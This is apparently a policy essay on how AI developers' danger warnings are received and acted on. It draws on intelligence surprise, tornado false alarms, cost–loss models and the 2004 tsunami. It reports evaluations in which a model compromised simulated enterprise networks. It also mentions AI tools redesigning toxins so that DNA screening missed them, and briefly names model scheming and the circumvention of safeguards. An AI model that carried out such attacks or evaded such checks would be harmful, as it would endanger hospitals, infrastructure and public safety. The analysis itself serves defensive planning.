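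Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, puts much more of the blame on individuals. His main evidence concerns the "special means", secret listening devices that might have revealed Egypt's intentions. Zeira chose not to activate them and didn't tell his superiors. In *Sudden Attack*, a review of Bar-Joseph's work, Siman-Tov (2020) explains Zeira's defence that he didn't pass his own responsibilities up to senior officers. Bar-Joseph rejects this, though he concedes that Zeira's reasons are a mystery "not likely to be fully solved" (The Wilson Quarterly, 2014). If Elazar and Dayan thought the devices were running and producing nothing, the silence would have reassured them. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz examines whether Zeira misled them deliberately and how likely the devices were to have given a warning.

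Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy, thought surprise would keep happening whoever was in charge. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), he argued that more information does not necessarily prevent surprise. One reason he gave is that, paradoxically, the riskier an attack seems, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky for the attacker. He advised armies to encourage competing estimates, to mobilise when in doubt, and to plan as though they would get no warning.

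The American failure is good evidence for Handel. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) describes how US officials had plenty of signs of an attack but assumed that Israel's military superiority would deter one. They had no equivalent of Zeira, though they gave weight to Israeli opinion. The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, is further evidence. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) cites reports that Israeli intelligence had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier and thought it unrealistic. This was after five decades of reforms, though we can't count the surprises they may have prevented.

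Bar-Joseph is probably right that a different intelligence chief could have given Israel more time in 1973. But neither a country nor a hospital can rely on appointing the right person, so Handel's advice is the safer basis for planning.

### What researchers have measured about false alarms

Officials often worry that people will ignore warnings after too many false alarms. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because the National Weather Service issues many of them and records whether a tornado follows each one. About 75% are false alarms.

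In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) estimated how casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 changed with the local false-alarm rate, which varies across the country. Holding other factors constant, they found that where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. They also estimated that the fall in the national rate over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

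These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and didn't observe how people responded to warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, but a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict what people thought the rate was. Either false alarms affect people even when they don't keep track of them, or those counties differ in some other way that the model didn't account for.

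People also disagree with forecasters about what a false alarm is. The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. Someone who watched a tornado pass a mile outside that area might think the warning was a good one.

In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect*, 2019) found that neither the actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had also mostly found no cry wolf effect.

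Repeated warnings may get a weaker response even when the danger is real. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* tracked 580,000 phones during the wildfires of February 2024 in Valparaíso, Chile. Connectivity in the warned areas dropped by 80% within 90 minutes of the first evacuation alerts. Later alerts had less effect, presumably in part because the people most willing to leave had already gone.

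False alarms probably reduce the response to warnings somewhat, at least for tornadoes, but a few don't destroy it. The comparison with AI is loose, because sheltering from a tornado takes a household minutes, whereas an emergency shutdown can take a hospital days of work. Whether an uncertain warning justifies a shutdown is a separate question. Explaining errors honestly may also help. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism about both the message and the source.

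### Warnings that double as advertisements

People have an extra reason to doubt warnings from AI developers, who make money from the models they warn about. A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release is also saying that it is very capable.

The charge goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable English paragraphs. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 looks feeble now, and people still cite it as an example of a developer raising a false alarm. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI had presented the delay partly as an experiment in how to release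 models. As with May 1973, we can't tell from the absence of harm whether the caution was unnecessary.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026 came with a commercial product. Members of Project Glasswing could use the model at $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Anthropic gave members free credits and chose not to put the model on general sale. These decisions are only weak evidence that the warning was sincere, because exclusivity can make a product more desirable.

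A company can want publicity and also be right about the danger, so arguing about its motives won't settle much. Letting someone outside the company test the model is a better reply to doubts about its warning.

### What outside tests of Mythos found

The UK AI Security Institute was well placed to do this because it had been running the same tests of cyber skills since 2023, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes, and could compare Mythos fairly with earlier models. One of the two kinds of test it used was capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

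The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The AI Security Institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These results support Anthropic's central claim that the model was a real advance, but they are less conclusive about how dangerous it is. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%. The simulated networks also had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. A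 bank shouldn't conclude that it is safe, because the tests didn't show that Mythos would fail against such a company.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before.

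The institute's wider figures also partly support the sceptics. In February it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. So Anthropic was right about the capability, but OpenAI soon had a comparable model. This makes the warning more urgent for an operator, because one company's restraint offers less protection.

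CAISI appears not to have published detailed results from its own testing that could be compared with the British result. American operators therefore had to rely mainly on a foreign government's evaluation, the developer's account and remarks by politicians.

### How a senator's remark changed as it spread

Senator Warner's claim in June that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems shows how unreliable evidence can become when it is repeated second-hand. According to SecurityWeek, Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Warner was describing an authorised test and using it to argue for faster testing of models before release.

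Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, quoted the remark accurately, but people on social media repeated it without the context. Many readers took it to mean that an AI had broken into the NSA from outside, and some posts claimed that the NSA had confirmed this, though it had published no such confirmation. On June 21 Joshi explained what Warner had meant. Only after that did an official give the Associated Press a milder account.

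The correction was also easy to misread, because headlines about a debunked claim could suggest that nothing had happened. Even in the mildest account, an AI quickly found flaws in some of the government's most secure systems. Officials could have prevented both mistakes with a short statement. They needed to say only that the test was authorised, how many systems it covered and whether the model got in, without naming any system.

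### Which warnings persuade officials

Officials hear many warnings at once, from agencies, companies, journalists and campaigners who disagree with one another. Christoph Meyer of King's College London wondered whether people who write about warnings had exaggerated how good the warnings were and underestimated how hard it is to know whom to believe, according to the university's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*.

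*Warning about War*, by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, compares how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The warnings came from the governments' and organisations' own analysts and diplomats, and from journalists and aid groups. Meyer and colleagues argue that whether a warning persuades depends on the kind of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the person warning and the person listening. They dispute the usual complaint that officials simply lack receptiveness and political will.

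Four conflicts are too few to show how much each factor matters, and a software flaw is easier to demonstrate than a coming massacre. But the point about relationships fits what happened in 2026. Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon when it warned Washington about Mythos, and some officials wouldn't discuss the model. A developer can't repair a relationship like that in the week it finds something dangerous, so its notice has to give a suspicious reader reasons to believe it.

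### What makes a notice believable

Replication by an outside body is the most persuasive of these reasons because it doesn't depend on trusting the developer, but the outsiders have to run their own test. An agency that merely reads a developer's report and endorses it adds little, just as American agreement with Israel in 1973 added little because both countries reasoned from the same assumption. If the danger is too urgent to wait for replication, the developer can send the notice immediately, say that nobody has yet repeated the result, and follow up when somebody has.

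The developer should report any serious disagreement among its staff as well as its numerical confidence. An Israeli minister would have read "low probability" very differently after learning that five of six senior analysts expected war.

Numerical probabilities also make it possible to judge a developer's record. Suppose a developer issues four separate warnings, each giving a 25% chance that criminals will exploit a flaw within six months. Even if the estimates are exactly right, there is about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that no attacks happen, so critics who then called the warnings false alarms would have a weak case. With twenty such warnings, the chance of no attacks falls to about 0.3%, and the critics would have a strong case unless recipients had prevented the attacks by acting.

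Each developer should therefore publish a list of its past warnings, with the date of each, the probability it gave, what happened and what recipients did. Anthropic could start with its forecast of when many other companies would match Mythos, a forecast that is about to be tested. Warnings that must stay secret for now could be added later. The studies of tornado warnings suggest that people will keep responding even if many of the listed warnings did not come true.

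Finally, the notice should not offer anything for sale. This is hard because access to a model like Mythos may be one of the best ways to find the flaws. The developer can describe that offer in a separate document, or leave it to a government agency that can also mention competitors' tools. The notice should include at least one useful step that a recipient can take without paying the developer, such as blocking access to an administration page from the internet.

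## When preparation is worth its cost, and how much time it needs

A hospital's finance director can fully believe a developer's notice and still be right to refuse to pay for preparations. Preparing costs money whether or not an attack comes, and work that takes a year won't help much against an attack in two months. Weather forecasters have a simple way to weigh the cost of preparing against the danger, and it can be extended to account for time.

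### The cost–loss model

Suppose a harmful event has probability p. Preparing for it costs C, whether or not it happens, and anyone unprepared when it happens loses L. If preparation would prevent the whole loss, the choice is between paying C for certain and losing p × L on average. Preparing is therefore worth its cost when p is greater than C/L.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model back to 1922 and collects ratios from real decisions. C/L was 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards. A highways department should therefore send out its gritters whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight. When the chance is only just above that, about seven trips in eight will be unnecessary, but the department will still have been right to make them.

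A yes-or-no forecast helps only some people because their ratios differ so much. Richardson studied forecasts of rain five days ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Yes-or-no forecasts gave people with a ratio of about 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but did not help people with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of people, since each person could choose how likely rain had to be before they acted. More recently, *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather-forecasting system, used the model to judge the value of the system's forecasts.

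AI developers have the same reason to give numbers. A bank and a small clinic that receive the same notice probably have very different ratios, and the developer doesn't know either one.

### How notice changes the answer

Preparation rarely prevents the whole loss. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) divides the loss into a part that action can prevent and a part that it can't. The threshold then becomes C divided by the preventable part.

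How much of the loss someone can prevent depends on how much notice they have. Let b(t) be the share they can prevent with t days' notice. Preparing now is worthwhile when p × b(t) × L is greater than C.

A hypothetical hospital group could spend $2 million to replace exposed equipment, and an attack would cost it $50 million if it were unprepared. With 30 days' notice, it could prevent 40% of the loss, or $20 million, so it should spend the money if the chance of an attack is above 10%. With 90 days' notice, it could prevent 80%, or $40 million, so it should spend the money if the chance is above 5%. If the developer puts the chance at 7%, replacing the equipment saves an average of $800,000 after expenses with 90 days' notice, but loses an average of $600,000 with 30 days' notice.

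Flood engineers have tried to estimate b(t) for real places. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-540* (1996), a technical letter on flood warning, uses a "day curve" that shows the most damage people could avoid with a given warning time. Planners can use it to check whether the benefits they claim are realistic. A National Weather Service study covered 116 stretches of a river system where, without warnings, floods would do an expected $3 million of damage to homes each year. Only a third of that damage was preventable. Reliable warnings that gave people 6 to 12 hours to act would save at least two-thirds of that preventable damage, after costs, but the estimate assumed efficient local organisations and complete public cooperation.

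That assumption matters a lot. Kreibich, Hudson and Merz (2021), in *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning*, compared similar households among 4,468 that lost property in six German floods, and found that warnings reduced financial losses only where people knew what to do. The researchers asked about this months afterwards, when people who had saved their furniture might have been more likely to say they had known what to do. They also interviewed only households that had lost something, which leaves out anyone who prepared well enough to lose nothing. The finding is still plausible, and it means b(t) could be close to zero for a hospital with no plan, however much notice it gets.

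Deciding also uses up part of t. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on warnings of tipping points, separates the time to reach a decision from the time for the action to take effect. If the hospital group's board needs 20 days to approve the money, 30 days' notice leaves 10 days for the work, while 90 days' notice leaves 70.

### Why cheap steps come first

The hospital group can decide on parts of its $2 million separately. Suppose that $100,000 pays for blocking internet access to administration pages and changing default passwords, and that these steps would prevent $5 million of the loss. They are worth taking at any probability above 2%. With 30 days' notice, the other $1.9 million would prevent a further $15 million, so it is worth spending only if the probability is above about 12.7%.

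Judging the steps as a single package can therefore lead the group to do too little or too much. At 5%, it would reject the whole package, including the cheap steps worth taking. At 11%, it would approve the whole package, which would save $200,000 on average, even though the cheap steps alone would save $450,000.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* considers the extreme case, in which an action has benefits and no costs. Such an action doesn't need a warning, because people should take it anyway. Changing default passwords comes close to this. A developer's warning about a new model may finally persuade a hospital to change them, but the hospital could have justified doing so years earlier.

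### Early and vague, or late and exact

Suppose the hospital group can have one of two warnings. The first comes 90 days ahead and gives an 8% chance of an attack. The second comes seven days ahead and is always right, but by then the same $2 million would prevent only $5 million, a tenth of the loss.

Acting on the early warning saves $1.2 million on average (8% of $40 million, minus $2 million). Acting on the late warning saves $3 million in the 8% of cases in which an attack is coming and costs nothing in the rest, for an average saving of $240,000. The early, vague warning is worth five times as much. If the chance of an attack were below about 5.4%, though, the late warning would be worth more, because acting on the early one would too often mean paying for equipment the group didn't need.

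The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers describes a flood warning system that issued a warning when the flow upstream reached 200 cubic feet per second. Its forecasts were correct 36% of the time, and people got at least half an hour's warning 69% of the time. Raising the trigger to 400 made more than 80% of forecasts correct, but people then got that half hour only about 40% of the time. Someone who only has to move a car should prefer the lower trigger, while a factory owner who loses a day's production at each evacuation might prefer the higher one.

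Waiting for better information can also mean that help comes too late for the people who most need it. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner with a fixed budget who must choose when to help people at varying risk of, for example, eviction. Each month's observations improve the planner's prediction for each person, but those at greatest risk are evicted first, leaving the planner to choose among people whose risks are harder to tell apart. Helping early works better than waiting when the budget is large or people's risks differ widely.

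Water companies' defences differ widely, so an agency with money to help a hundred of them may do better to start with the obviously weak ones than to spend a year surveying every company first. The model assumes that failures are independent, so it fits less well when a single flaw exposes every company on the same day.

Senders have a good argument for waiting before they warn. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) gives an example in which withdrawing a warning counts as 15 times worse than failing to warn early. The forecaster should then demand more confidence for an early warning than for one at the usual time. An agency that fears embarrassment could therefore reasonably stay silent even when the probability is high enough that a hospital would want to know. One solution is for the agency to give the probability and recommend only cheap steps,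 because that advice is much less embarrassing to withdraw.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows p for a new kind of attack. Zhu and colleagues could correct a weather model's forecasts using its record. If an event happens 40% of the time when half of the model's runs predict it, forecasters can give its probability as 40% instead of 50%. AI developers have issued far too few warnings to be corrected this way. The hospital group can still ask whether p is likely to be above or below its 5% threshold. If it thinks 3% and 15% are equally plausible, it should use the average, 9%, and prepare, rather than treat p as zero because the true figure is uncertain.

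Another assumption of the model is that whoever pays for preparation bears the loss. Suppose that $40 million of the $50 million would fall on patients and neighbouring hospitals. With 30 days' notice, the group's $2 million of preparation would then prevent only $4 million of its own losses, and a board that considered only those losses would wait until an attack was more likely than not. For society as a whole, the threshold is still 10%. Grants or legal duties could close this gap, but better warnings can't.

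Richardson notes that the model also simplifies by putting every consequence into numbers, which is hard with deaths, and by assuming that people care only about their average expense over many decisions. That assumption doesn't hold for a small water company that one attack would bankrupt, so such a company should prepare at lower probabilities than the formula suggests.

Attackers, unlike weather, also react to preparation. If one hospital improves its defences, criminals may attack another hospital instead, so the country benefits less than the first hospital does. If most hospitals improve their defences, criminals may give up on hospitals, and the country benefits more. A public warning might even raise p, because attackers could learn from it what is possible.

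In *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues apply similar reasoning to disaster aid and caution that it gives accurate values only under certain conditions. They recommend working out a forecast's value with the people who will act on it. This is good advice for AI too, because only the operator knows what its own preparations would cost.

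### Thirty days, ninety or fourteen

A draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days of early access to AI models, but the White House cut this to 30 days in the final version. According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, the Pentagon would have used the 90 days to secure its own systems and alert other organisations to flaws, while some AI companies argued for 14 days.

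According to the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with securing the shorter window. The three figures look more like negotiating positions than estimates of how long anyone needs to prepare.

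A longer window has drawbacks. Ninety days can be longer than the time between a developer's releases. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn that even 30 days could delay access to new capabilities for businesses that rely on frontier models. Some of those businesses defend computer systems.

### How long the work takes

Patching is the quickest of the main kinds of preparation. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) measured how fast organisations fixed flaws that CISA had listed as known to be exploited. Thirty days after a patch came out, organisations had fixed only about 15% of these flaws. They took about 55 days to fix half, and about 8% remained after a year. Mass exploitation typically became detectable within five days.

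Those figures count from the day a patch is available. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found, so organisations might need about 70 days from the first report to finish half the repairs. They can move faster in an emergency, but on these figures only the 90-day window would have been long enough for even half the repairs. Fixing half the flaws could also provide less than half the protection, since an attacker may need only one that is still open.

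Replacing cryptography usually takes years. In 2005 Chinese researchers published an attack on SHA-1, a function that computers relied on to check that files and certificates were genuine. The main browsers stopped trusting SHA-1 certificates only in 2017, the year researchers first carried out a full attack. NIST plans to retire the function completely by the end of 2030.

The work goes much faster when a few companies control both ends of a connection. Google's Chrome browser turned on quantum-resistant key exchange by default in 2024, and by late 2025 more than half of the human web traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare used it. But changing the key exchange doesn't replace certificates or old equipment in places like hospitals.

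Biological defences fall in between. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020. Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of its vaccine 65 days later, and American regulators authorised their first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, after eleven months. This unusual speed relied on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and mRNA. Governments and the vaccine coalition CEPI have since set a goal of developing a future vaccine within 100 days, but most people would still have to wait for factories to make enough doses.

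| Time | Notice to the US government | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | What some AI companies wanted | Average time for maintainers to patch a serious flaw |
| 30 days | Maximum under the June order | Organisations install about 15% of urgent patches |
| 55 days | | Organisations install half of them |
| 90 days | Maximum under the May draft | |
| 100 days | | Goal for a new vaccine |
| 11 months | | First COVID-19 vaccine authorised in the US |
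| 12 years | | Browsers stop trusting SHA-1 certificates after the first serious attack |

A month is therefore enough for the cheap steps and for urgent repairs at well-run organisations. A government could at best start anything larger in that time.

### The biology warnings of 2025

Preparations that take the longest need the earliest warnings, and AI developers warned early about biological risks. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That month, Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards.

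Eighty-seven days later, Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 4. The company added filters to block help with biological and other weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. It hadn't established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these measures, but could no longer rule it out. In a small trial, Anthropic had given people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

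On June 18, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach its "High" level in biology, meaning they could help people with little training create known biological threats. It released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having reached that level, 29 days later. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was acting as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level.

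Perhaps the most useful government response concerned companies that make DNA to order. Someone who has instructions for making a virus usually still needs its genetic material. A DNA company can check each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Under a 2024 American framework, researchers with federal funding were to buy only from companies that made both checks.

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered that the framework be replaced within 90 days. The order came before Anthropic released Opus 4 and was mainly about risky laboratory research, so the developers' warnings can't have contributed much to it. The replacement was due in August but still hadn't appeared at the end of the year. In July, the president's AI Action Plan had acknowledged that AI could help people make pathogens, and had proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use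 companies that screen both orders and customers.

Two later proposals went further. The European Commission included screening rules in its proposed Biotech Act in December 2025, and early in 2026 US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require DNA companies to carry out screening.

Screening software also needs continual updates. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software often missed them. They worked confidentially with screening companies on a fix and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. The updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

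The American government moved partly in the opposite direction on countermeasures. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and officials argued that the vaccines didn't protect well enough against respiratory infections. But mRNA technology made the 65-day start in 2020 possible, so the decision probably reduced b(t) for a new virus. The White House then ordered cyber-only tests in June 2026, which left biology to CAISI's voluntary agreements.

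Some evidence supports the officials who doubted the warnings. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, and the results were compatible with anything from AI slightly hindering novices to more than doubling their success rate. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and today's models are far more capable.

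In the cost–loss model, this disagreement matters less than it seems because the possible loss is so large. If screening cost $100 million a year and prevented a tenth of the losses from a $1 trillion pandemic, it would be worth the money at any annual probability of such a pandemic above 0.1%. Those figures are invented, but COVID-19 cost far more than $1 trillion. A government could have doubted most of what the developers told it and still found screening worthwhile.

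### The adaptation buffer

Attackers usually can't make full use of a new capability as soon as a developer discovers it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability in cheaper or open models. She argues that governments can't hold back the spread of capabilities for long and should use this period to prepare.

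Estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed ones vary. In late 2024 Epoch AI put the gap at about a year. A year later, using a broader measure of capability, it put the gap at about three months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months. For models that can run on a single gaming graphics card, Epoch AI estimated six to twelve months. In June 2026 Anthropic gave the same range for how long many other companies would take to match Mythos.

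These are mostly averages across general tests. An open model may match a closed one at school mathematics and still be much worse at breaking into networks, which would make the real buffer longer. The buffer could also be shorter if someone steals the closed model or gets around the safeguards on its public version.

Falling costs will tend to shorten the buffer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, it falls tenfold in about two years, and at the fastest, in about seven months. Barnett also notes that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few. Once a developer publishes a model with a dangerous capability for download, the buffer for that capability ends and nobody can restore it.

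If open models lag by three to twelve months, they would have matched Claude Opus 4 in general ability between August 2025 and May 2026. The time to prepare after the 2025 biology warnings has therefore probably run out. In the first seven months of that period, the United States did not replace its screening framework or make screening compulsory.

The buffer also affects how much the choice between 30 and 90 days matters. If the buffer is three months, extending the government's window from 30 days to 90 increases the total notice from about four months to six. If the buffer is a year, the same extension adds only about 15%. In either case, the country gains most if operators start work at the beginning of the government's window, since a hospital that first hears of the danger when an open model appears has no buffer.

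### Earlier notice

Governments could get more time to prepare if developers reported before a model was finished. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that a company planning a large training run should tell its government when training will start and finish, how much computing power it will use, how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model is likely to approach a risk threshold. Evaluators could then keep staff free, and cyber agencies could prepare.

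To the objection that this would burden companies, Belfield answers that they already have the information, since nobody spends so much on training without a plan. Release dates and computing budgets are commercially sensitive, but a company can share them with a government in confidence. He also concedes that training can produce surprises. A developer can predict fairly well that a model will be better than the last one, but much less well that it will be able to break into a particular industrial controller. Notice of this kind is strategic warning and would mostly justify setting aside time and money.

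In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose that developers report the simpler capabilities a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. In their analogy, a thief robbing a vault must be able to pick locks, which in turn requires good hand–eye coordination. They would arrange these precursor capabilities in zones that approach an agreed red line. Developers would tell a body such as UK AISI as soon as internal tests found a precursor capability, and the body would protect the information more closely as the model got nearer to the line.

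Their criticism of existing practice is well founded. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o 86 days after releasing the model, too late to serve as advance notice. They also consider the European Union's two-week limit for reporting a high-impact model too long.

The proposal is harder to apply than the vault example suggests. Many precursors are ordinary skills. Writing good software, for instance, is a step towards hacking but also towards many harmless things. If developers reported every such step, an agency would constantly receive notices of unlikely dangers. Models may also acquire skills in an unexpected order. Pistillo and Stix illustrate their zones with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, but they describe the list as an example that needs more work.

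Progress in hacking may be easier to divide into stages because testers can count the steps a model completes in an attack. In the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack, the average number of steps completed rose from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos, which Anthropic announced about two months later. An official who saw the first result could not have predicted the second exactly, but would have had good reason to ask hospitals to start on the inexpensive preparations.

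The cost–loss model can guide the response to a precursor notice. If a notice arrives nine months ahead and the hospital group could then prevent 90% of its loss, spending the full $2 million is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above about 4.4%. A precursor might raise that probability only to 3%, which would justify the $100,000 of cheap steps but not replacing the equipment. The group could also use the time to get prices and delivery times. If the developer later reports that the finished model can carry out the attack, the board can approve the rest of the spending in a day instead of 20.

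## Getting the warning to those who must act

A developer's warning usually goes first to officials in a capital city. It then has to pass through several more hands before it reaches the people who must install a patch or find the money, such as a hospital's board. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 is the clearest case of a warning that stopped before it reached the people who needed it. The tsunami killed more than 220,000 people, according to The Jakarta Post's *The devastating 2004 tsunami* (2014). Most died in Indonesia, where the waves arrived quickly, but about 35,000 died in Sri Lanka, where the first wave took nearly two hours to arrive.

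### What the warning centre knew in 2004

The earthquake struck off Sumatra just before eight in the morning on December 26. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected it within minutes. NOAA, the US agency that runs the centre, later published a timeline based partly on phone records, but had not verified when the waves arrived (NOAA, 2004).

| Time after the earthquake | At the warning centre | On the coasts |
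|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Staff send a first bulletin stating that the Pacific is safe | Waves are about to reach northern Sumatra |
| 1 hour 5 minutes | Staff raise the magnitude to 8.5 and add that a tsunami is possible near the epicentre | |
| 1 hour 46 minutes | | Waves begin to hit Sri Lanka, India and Thailand |
| 3 hours 31 minutes | | Waves begin to hit the Maldives |
| 4 hours 13 minutes | Reuters reports 150 dead in Sri Lanka | |
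| 4 hours 33 minutes | Staff email tsunami scientists, citing Reuters | |
| 7 hours 16 minutes | Staff join a call with US embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius | Waves have passed Mauritius and are reaching north-east Africa |

For the first hour, the scientists had little reason to think a large tsunami was crossing the Indian Ocean. They had no buoys there, and they had estimated the magnitude at about 8.0, which implies roughly a thirtieth of the earthquake's actual energy. Their job was to protect the Pacific, and they correctly reported that it was safe. The first bulletin went to an automated email and fax list of colleagues around the Pacific Rim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Tremor, Then a Sigh of Relief, Before the Cataclysm Rushed In*.

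After raising its estimate of the earthquake's magnitude to 8.5, the centre had about 40 minutes before the waves reached Sri Lanka. *Extreme Waves* (Smith, 2006) says the centre tried to contact countries in the tsunami's path but had no system ready for doing so. In the Los Angeles Times article *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded*, a tsunami expert named Murty blamed the countries instead, saying "nobody really responded". NOAA's timeline gives little support for his claim, since it lists a call to Australia in those 40 minutes but none to Sri Lanka, India or Thailand.

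*Warning for the 26 December 2004 tsunamis* concludes that nobody could reasonably have expected an effective warning, given the knowledge and procedures of the time. This is probably right for Sri Lanka. An official in Colombo who took a call from Hawaii would have had 40 minutes on a Sunday morning to clear hundreds of kilometres of beach, without sirens or a plan.

The conclusion is less convincing for east Africa. When Reuters reported the deaths in Sri Lanka, the wave was still about three hours from the African coast, but the centre did not speak to the embassies until the wave was arriving. Kenyan officials who had heard the news cleared their beaches, and one person died there. A low tide also helped. About 300 people died in Somalia, which had no working central government to pass the news on.

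Experts had been asking for a warning system outside the Pacific since 1985. The Indian Ocean now has one, with national centres that receive messages and issue their own warnings, according to NOAA.

### Simeulue

The island of Simeulue lies close to where the earthquake began and had less time before the tsunami arrived than any other inhabited place, yet only seven of its roughly 78,000 people died. *Smong* (2006), by McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, reports that islanders had passed down the story of a 1907 tsunami, along with a rule to run to the hills after strong shaking. In the village of Langi, the wave came about eight minutes after the shaking, and everyone survived.

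The islanders could act without a message from anyone because they recognised the sign, knew what to do and had hills nearby. But their rule depended on feeling the earthquake, and most people in Sri Lanka hadn't felt it. A water company is in the same position as Sri Lanka, because it gets no sign when a model in a laboratory becomes able to break into its equipment.

### Chile, Japan and the Philippines

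Countries with warning systems have also failed to get people off the coast. In Chile, the navy's oceanographic service judged whether a tsunami was coming and a civilian emergency office told the public. After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake of February 27, 2010, the navy's service issued an alert within about 20 minutes, but the civilian office found its messages unclear. The service then cancelled the alert while large waves were still arriving, and officials told people there was no danger. The tsunami killed more than 150 people, and each agency later blamed the other. Most coastal residents had already gone uphill on their own, which kept the toll from being far worse. Many of the dead were campers and other visitors who didn't know the local custom of doing so.

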